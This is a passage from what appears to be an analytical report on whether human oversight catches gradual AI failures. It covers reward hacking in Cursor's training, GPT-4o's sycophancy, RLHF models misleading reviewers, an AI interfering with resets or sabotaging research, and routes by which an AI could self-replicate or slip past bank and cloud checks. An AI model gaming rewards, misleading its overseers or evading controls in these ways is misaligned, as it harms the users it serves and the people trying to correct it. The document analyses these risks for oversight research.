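Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, combine the two parts as O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases a well-trained system still gets wrong. They treat each wrong answer as doing the maximum damage, so if one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the second term is 0.001T, as in the table. Better retraining can shrink the first term but not the second.

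Older theory explains why. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) studies learners that get only partial feedback. It shows that for problems with two possible outcomes, apart from some degenerate cases, the best achievable regret over T rounds is zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T. It calls problems where regret grows like T hopeless. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that this happens when no feedback can reveal the best action, for example because two actions always produce the same feedback.

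The T^(2/3) group is more encouraging because the learner can find out which action is better by accepting a large loss. The utility, for example, could take apart a sample of parts from each supplier. After a million decisions, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T and 1,000,000 for T. An expensive test can therefore restore the guarantee if someone thinks to run it.

Undetected losses like the supplier's are one form of the gradual deterioration Christiano warned about. He thought it could happen even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change took thousands of days. In a later interview (Filan, 2021), he compared humanity to a rich person whose instructions never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable. He called this gradual deterioration his default picture of failure, partly because he didn't expect people to push back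 very hard.

### When the judge's mistakes follow a pattern

Random mistakes by a judge matter much less than consistent ones. If a judge rejects some good outputs and accepts some bad ones by chance, the errors should average out over training, but a judge who always overlooks the same flaw teaches the AI that the flaw is acceptable.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks for a way to tolerate consistent mistakes by human judges. It assumes that the judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. In its version of debate, the AI arguing against a statement can replace the human judge's answers with its own on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the AI defending the statement can win only with an argument that would survive that many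 errors.

It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but AI systems trained to win debates could end up asking mostly questions from that 1%. A commenter asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some questions and compare the results. Another was to raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which would base the safety margin on what is competitive instead of what is safe.

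Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that do safety research and learn from human approval. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch. In most fields, later experiments or real-world results eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research the errors may be exposed too late, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system first.

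*Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a news summary of the company's account, describes a small, practical example. Cursor's training process at first discarded broken tool calls, which are faulty requests to run a program or edit a file. Because a broken call could never earn a bad score, the model learned to make them to avoid negative feedback. Retraining every five hours didn't solve the problem, because the training signal left out the discarded calls. Cursor fixed it by counting broken calls as failures.

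### Stopping errors from building up

Overseers can also limit how many errors combine. Buhl and colleagues describe a system that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the system sends out a research paper and the developers reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging the research would take some minimum number of bad actions, and try to show that the system can't take that many in one run.

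For example, suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, a run will have about 10 bad actions and almost no chance of reaching 50. But if errors carried over from one run to the next, five runs would produce about 50. An average error rate of 1% across all runs also wouldn't rule out sabotage, since most of the errors might fall in a single run.

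Buhl and colleagues point out several ways this could fail. The system might interfere with the reset, or become able to do more damage with each action as training continues. Over a long series of papers, it might also include statements that are misleading but not technically false. They say that checking each paper for false claims might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and that other methods might be needed.

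The reset works because a data centre has a clean state to return to, but a reset couldn't bring back the skills of the utility's retired planners or the local engineering firm.

### Small risks of something irreversible

The √T guarantee is also too weak if each decision carries a small chance of permanent disaster. If retraining keeps the total risk after T decisions to 0.01 × √T, then after 10,000 decisions the total is 1, and the chance of having avoided disaster is about 37%. After a million decisions, the average risk per decision has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but the total has risen to 10, and the chance of having avoided disaster is about 1 in 22,000.

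In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning methods with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially try all possible behaviours. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The aim is a high overall chance of avoiding it, which is the product of those probabilities. The learner can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. They prove that, in general, any method either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

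The result is much better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, because the learner can then do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains the basic idea, which is that the learner acts alone in situations similar to ones the mentor has advised on and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The paper also sets a stricter target than Christiano's, because total regret over the whole period must shrink towards zero as the period gets longer, whereas Christiano's target lets it grow.

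The mentor has a similar role to Christiano's catastrophe judge, and the method has the same limitation. It can make an AI only about as safe as its mentor. The utility's managers would have approved every step towards dependence, so asking them more often wouldn't have helped.

### What a sample of reviews would show

Overseers who can't read everything can still read a random sample and watch how often reviewers object. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers normally flag 2.0% of an AI's outputs and that the AI's behaviour then drifts so that they flag 2.2%. The overseers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The standard formula for comparing a rate p₁ with a known earlier rate p₀ is

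n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.020 and p₁ = 0.022, n is about 31,000 reviews. With no drift, reviewers would flag about 620 of these, give or take 25. To keep false alarms to 5%, the overseers should raise the alarm at around 661 flags. With the drift, reviewers would flag about 682 on average, and the alarm would go off roughly four times in five.

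A team that reviews 50 outputs a day would need about 620 working days to detect a rise in the rate of flawed outputs from 2% to 2.2%. If the AI produces 10,000 outputs a day, it will have produced more than 12,000 additional flawed outputs by then. The team could detect a sudden jump from 2% to 4% in about 390 reviews, or eight days. Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of reviews needed, so sampling is much slower to detect small changes than large ones.

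Several things could make the real number higher than 31,000:

- The overseers may not know the earlier rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from a sample as well, they need about 64,000 reviews from before the change and another 64,000 from after it.
- Reviewers may miss some of the new flaws. If they catch only half of them, the flagged rate rises to 2.1%, and detecting that takes about 123,000 reviews.
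- The outputs may not be independent. If they come in batches of 100, with a correlation of just 0.05 between outputs in the same batch, the requirement rises to roughly 185,000.

The last problem could be common with AI, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that many safety studies by AI agents that share training and methods may look like independent support for a conclusion when they all depend on the same error.

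AI reviewers could read 31,000 outputs very quickly, which would make a sample that large practical. But no number of reviews would detect drift that reviewers never flag. The flagged rate would stay at 2.0%, and the alarm would go off only by chance, about one time in 20. The flagged rate might even fall if training made the AI better at avoiding objections while the unseen harm increased.

Counting something other than objections can help reveal a problem. The same summary of Cursor's account describes a second case, in which the model started asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't changed. A clarifying question usually looks sensible, so someone reading one session at a time might well have approved of it. Cursor noticed the problem because it was also tracking how often the model edited code, and that rate fell.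 It then changed the reward.

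## Whether people notice harm in AI outputs that look fine

Cursor's model drifted towards asking too many questions, which did little damage. In April 2025, training on user reactions caused a more serious drift in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the company's tests didn't catch it before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It described the training and testing in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

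OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, which score the model's responses. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

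OpenAI reviews a new model in several ways before release:

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no result that blocked the release |
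| A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations mostly tested for malicious use, but here the model was too agreeable with users who meant no harm.

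The A/B test had a different weakness. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Users were therefore likely to approve of the update whether or not it was good for them, so the test was not an independent check on the training.

The expert testers came closest to catching the update's sycophancy. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A few felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. A specific complaint, such as "it agrees with me when I'm wrong," would have been a stronger reason to delay the release.

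OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched the early usage data and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to detect the problem, and the whole episode lasted about five.

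OpenAI could respond this quickly because it still had the old model. It couldn't undo what people had done on the new model's advice in the meantime, and neither account estimates how many people acted on it. The change was also large and reached users within two days, so they could easily compare the new version with the one they remembered. If the same shift had come in ten small updates over a year, far fewer people would probably have noticed it.

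OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics are good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Those changes should help catch another sycophantic model. But OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything and that it learns about subtler problems partly from real-world use.

### Harmful conversations that users liked

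The GPT-4o episode raises the question of how often people approve of conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looked for such conversations among 1.5 million that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these:

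- **Reality distortion:** the AI could lead the user to false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral questions to the AI. In a severe case, the user does this systematically and trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions and actions. In a severe case, this extends to many decisions in different parts of life.

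To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that clearly weren't relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, because a conversation rated moderate by a person and severe by the model would count as agreement. The initial filter also removed roughly one in ten of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe on any measure.

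Severe reality distortion potential was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic's summary. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. Small errors matter a lot at rates this low. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would be about 0.05% of all conversations. The researchers say their method doesn't give high-precision estimates.

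The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an overseer who sampled conversations at random would spend much of their time on the subject where the problem was rarest.

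Many of the severe conversations wouldn't have looked fine to a reviewer. In one group, people said that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the AI replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". These replies continued because the people receiving them welcomed them and probably nobody else was reading.

Other cases are much closer to harm from outputs that look acceptable. In one group, users asked what to write to someone they were romantically interested in, and the AI told them exactly what to say and how many hours to wait before sending it. One such reply is ordinary help, but these conversations had 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the users kept coming back for the next instruction without learning to manage for themselves. A reviewer would have to read much of the conversation to see the problem.

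The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief that the AI had encouraged. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, or about 270, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted. Many of those users said they regretted it, while most of those with false beliefs still held them. The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret following advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

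The researchers also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values. The ratings therefore reflected harm that users recognised, but a company relying on them would have counted much of the other harm as success.

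Training on ratings doesn't necessarily make this worse. Developers often use a preference model, which learns to predict which responses people prefer and scores new ones during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring answer. Selecting from a larger number of answers didn't substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering ones.

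The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, although the rise took several months. People also talked more about high-risk subjects, but the rates rose within those subjects too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more comfortable sharing personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about errors, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

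An overseer watching this trend as it happened would have known that something was changing, but not whether it was the AI, the users or the mix of people giving ratings. The researchers couldn't tell even with a year of data. Their paper came out in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp increase, though Anthropic may have noticed the trend earlier.

### False claims that people didn't detect

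The Claude study had no control group, so it couldn't show how much the AI changed what people believed or did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either an AI or a human trying to persuade them, without being told which. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI moved people's ratings by about 13 points:

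| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

People who change their answers in a survey may not change what they do, so the fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

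When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change somebody's views for long. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

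The decay matters less for decisions that people make only once, such as a manager's approval of a plan, because the manager may not have doubts until after approving it.

The AI's advantage seemed to come mainly from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool. The coaching had made no statistically significant difference.

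The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

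This is good evidence that false claims can get past ordinary readers in a conversation. It is weaker evidence about overseers, because the participants weren't reviewing anything and had no particular reason to check. Someone who checked could have found many of the errors, as the researchers did with an automated system that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might persuade the people auditing it, but they didn't test this, and their AI was following instructions to persuade.

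If the same effect applies to people reviewing an AI's plans, an organisation could limit how much the AI writes to defend those plans. But participants who talked to the slower, briefer AI also felt they had learned less, so reviewers might lose some useful information.

### Reviewers paid to find mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people who were trying to find errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on a reward that imitates human judgements of its outputs. The researchers wanted to know whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

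The researchers used two small models, one for questions about long texts and one for programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. These reviewers earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. Both tasks had answer keys or thorough tests, so the researchers could check both the models' outputs and the reviewers' judgements.

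The training barely changed how often the models were right. The reviewers nevertheless approved more of their outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
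| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers seemed to be trying just as hard. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Its incorrect programs tended to be harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their tests, but these programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

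The programming reward was easy to exploit because a program only had to pass the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose it because their reviewers also tended to write a few simple tests. The reward's results matched a reviewer's judgments almost as well as two reviewers' judgments matched each other.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later reviewed the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They say the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

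This doesn't show that the other experiments would also fail, but the table's percentages are no longer a reliable guide to how much ordinary training misleads reviewers. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The GPT-4o episode is now better evidence that training on approval can make a deployed model worse in ways that approval ratings don't reveal. But that episode involved flattery, which many people can recognise, and it doesn't show that a model would learn to defend wrong answers more convincingly.

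### Harm that nobody measures

People found all of these problems because they had a standard of comparison. OpenAI had an earlier version of the model, Wen and colleagues had answer keys, and Hackenburg and colleagues had a control group. Studies like these can't include a drift that nobody measured, so we can't use them to estimate what share of harmful drifts people eventually catch. Kulveit and colleagues admit that people may have no standard of comparison for slow changes to a whole society.

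None of these cases came close to a catastrophe either. People could roll back the model, change the training or stop using the chatbot. The cases show that harm can get past users and some kinds of review, but not that it would keep building up until nobody could reverse it.

Overseers could estimate how many flaws they miss by adding flawed outputs to a reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted flaws, or 75%, and also finds 60 real ones, there were probably about 80 real flaws in total, and about 20 got through. But this works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as the real ones. An overseer at OpenAI who hadn't thought of sycophancy wouldn't have planted any sycophantic replies, so the reviewers might have scored very well and still missed the real ones.

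Wen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to detect misleading outputs automatically with a probe, a tool that looks for signs of a behaviour in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this kind of probe separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with human feedback, it did little better than guessing. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported may have affected this comparison too, so it needs repeating on a properly trained model.

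## Whether dangerous projects can avoid physical and financial steps that others watch

When an overseer misses something in an AI's output, suppliers, banks or cloud companies may still notice part of the project as they fill orders, move money or rent out machines. The argument that a catastrophe requires noticeable steps depends heavily on these outsiders, but many of them have no duty to look.

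### Orders for DNA

Governments have concentrated on synthetic DNA, which companies make to order, more than on the other things a biological weapon requires. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA on site.

A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and also checks who the customer is. Both checks work even if nobody knows that an AI is involved. If an AI agent in a university laboratory ordered a dangerous sequence through the laboratory's account, the customer check would find a genuine university, but the sequence check could still stop the order.

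US rules on screening have changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an executive order that made screening a condition of federal research funding, and then to a second order in 2025 that reversed the first. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a replacement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

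Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must:

- screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop synthesizers must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

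It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. This is a large gap, because the people most likely to misuse DNA may well be outside federally funded research.

Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on one in *Science*, welcomed the policy but saw other problems. Drew Endy of Stanford University called verified screening real progress but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought some important wording was still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that trade-ins are voluntary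 for the many already in use. She also said dangerous pathogens don't have to come from synthetic DNA.

Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. One, from senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), would require screening by every provider that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. FAI, which helped organise the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). With that much industry support, cost probably isn't the main obstacle. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names congressional gridlock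 as one of the difficulties.

In the UK, screening is still voluntary. The government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024, and a later government policy paper said the increase in biosecurity risk from easier access to synthetic DNA may be small. Ministers have since become more worried. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that they were considering legislation, including a change to existing laws that would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and report warning signs to the authorities.

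The EU has no screening law in force, but the European Commission proposed one in December 2025, the *European Biotech Act* (2025). According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, it would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers. Most of the proposal covers other matters, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes its aim as making health biotechnology more competitive. A committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), and members raised bureaucracy, skilled workers and laboratory-grown meat.

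Until the act passes, protection in the EU depends on which supplier a customer chooses. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes current screening as uneven and compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding and a compulsory EU-wide rule. Hopkins thinks US rules could help abroad, because foreign suppliers that wanted access to the US market would have to follow them. That would take a rule like the one in the Cotton bill, because a condition on federal grants gives a foreign supplier much less reason to screen customers who don't have those grants.

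Suppliers that do screen orders also have to recognise the dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one order in a million is malicious and that screening wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every malicious order it catches, staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless ones. They could clear many of these quickly if they knew the customer, so screening orders and checking customers are much more useful together than either is alone.

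### Laboratories, shipments and chemicals

Outsiders are less likely to notice the other physical steps. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes unlicensed US biology laboratories that operated until somebody discovered them by accident. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and lab-made genetic material in an unlabelled tube looks much like any other sample.

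Experts can also miss dangerous material, even when nobody is trying to hide it. For years, the US Defense Department accidentally shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and other countries.

Chemical weapons are subject to stronger rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires member countries to declare facilities that handle certain dangerous chemicals and to accept international inspections. Companies that make or sell those chemicals therefore have to answer questions about them.

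Recognising a chemical weapons project may not be enough to stop it, as a case from before the convention shows. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built its own plant to make nerve agent. On 1 January 1995, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that traces of the agent had been found in soil near the cult's compound. The cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, and police raided the compound two days later. Of the four conditions for noticing to prevent harm, only timely action was clearly missing.

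### What novices can do in a laboratory

Laboratory skill is a different kind of barrier, because a lack of it can stop a project without alerting anyone. A person who spoils a cell culture, for example, throws it away and tries again.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI lowers this barrier. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied biological sciences. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have internet access plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have internet access without AI.

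The tasks, which used a harmless virus, stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal, an inventory that included irrelevant materials and as many attempts as they wanted. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work:

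- In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days earlier.
- Across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that combined all the tasks, which the researchers fitted after seeing the results, estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

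The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals probably don't explain the small effect. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers for the DNA task, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

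The trial is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people may have become better at using AI.

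The trial doesn't test whether outsiders would notice a project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so nobody had to rent a building or persuade a supplier to sell to them, which are the stages where somebody might ask questions. It also doesn't show that the nine successful people could have carried out a whole project, because the tasks were separate and some were easier than the real work. Still, five people with little experience and no AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so lack of skill won't stop everyone.

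An AI acting without a human partner would find it harder to avoid notice, because it would have to hire people or use automated laboratories. A hired technician might ask what the work was for, but would have less reason to ask after seeing only one ordinary-looking stage. The technician's employer might not know that the client was an AI.

### Money and computing power

An AI operating outside its developer's control would need computers to run on. Researchers call it self-replication when an AI gets a working copy of itself running on other machines. To do this, the AI would have to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the developer's systems. It would then need money, an account with a company that rents out computers, and a way to keep the copy running after somebody noticed it.

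The developer is best placed to see the first step, since a large model's weights are a very large file that should rarely leave the company's systems. Banks come next, and in most countries anti-money-laundering laws require them to check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies also check customers, but mainly to prevent fraud and unpaid bills.

Running a copy of the model needn't cost enough to attract attention. If a copy needs eight specialised chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, which is an ordinary bill for a small software company. Training a new leading model would be much easier to notice, because it takes a large data centre and few companies could supply one.

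*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how well models perform the separate skills needed for self-replication: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, getting a copy running on new machines and keeping it running. The researchers tested five leading models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when they counted only the hardest versions of the tasks.

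The models could rent machines from cloud companies and copy out weights when security was simple, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that these models weren't a credible threat, but that the ability to replicate could soon emerge if models improved at these tasks or had human help. A person who passed the identity check for the AI would remove one of the main obstacles.

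The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests for the best models that year, up from about 5% in 2023. The institute judged that an attempt was still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it hadn't seen a model try spontaneously. These results are from 2025 models, so they are a better guide to the trend than to what the newest systems can do.

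An AI can score well on separate skills and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it has a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it completes all four about 13% of the time. But with 20 separate attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 94%. Outsiders would then have to notice the failed attempts and connect them. A bank that rejects an application usually has no reason to warn a cloud company, and one cloud company may not know that another closed a similar account the day before.

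An AI could also avoid the checks by using access it already has. The electricity utility's AI pays suppliers every day, and the bank verified the utility's identity years ago. If the AI rented extra computers through the utility's account, the bank and the cloud company would both see a familiar customer paying a normal bill. The utility's managers would be best placed to object, but they are already the AI's overseers, so outsiders add very little protection in this case.

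An AI that broke into other people's computers would avoid payment and identity checks, and AI agents did break into outside systems in 2026. The AI would need to get past the owner's security, and the owner might notice higher electricity use or slower machines. Cloud companies would see nothing unusual unless the hijacked computers belonged to one of their customers.

### Attacks that stay digital

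Stealing data requires no materials or laboratory, so outsiders have to notice it from activity on computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious use of its AI coding tool, Claude Code, in mid-September 2025. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to break into other organisations.

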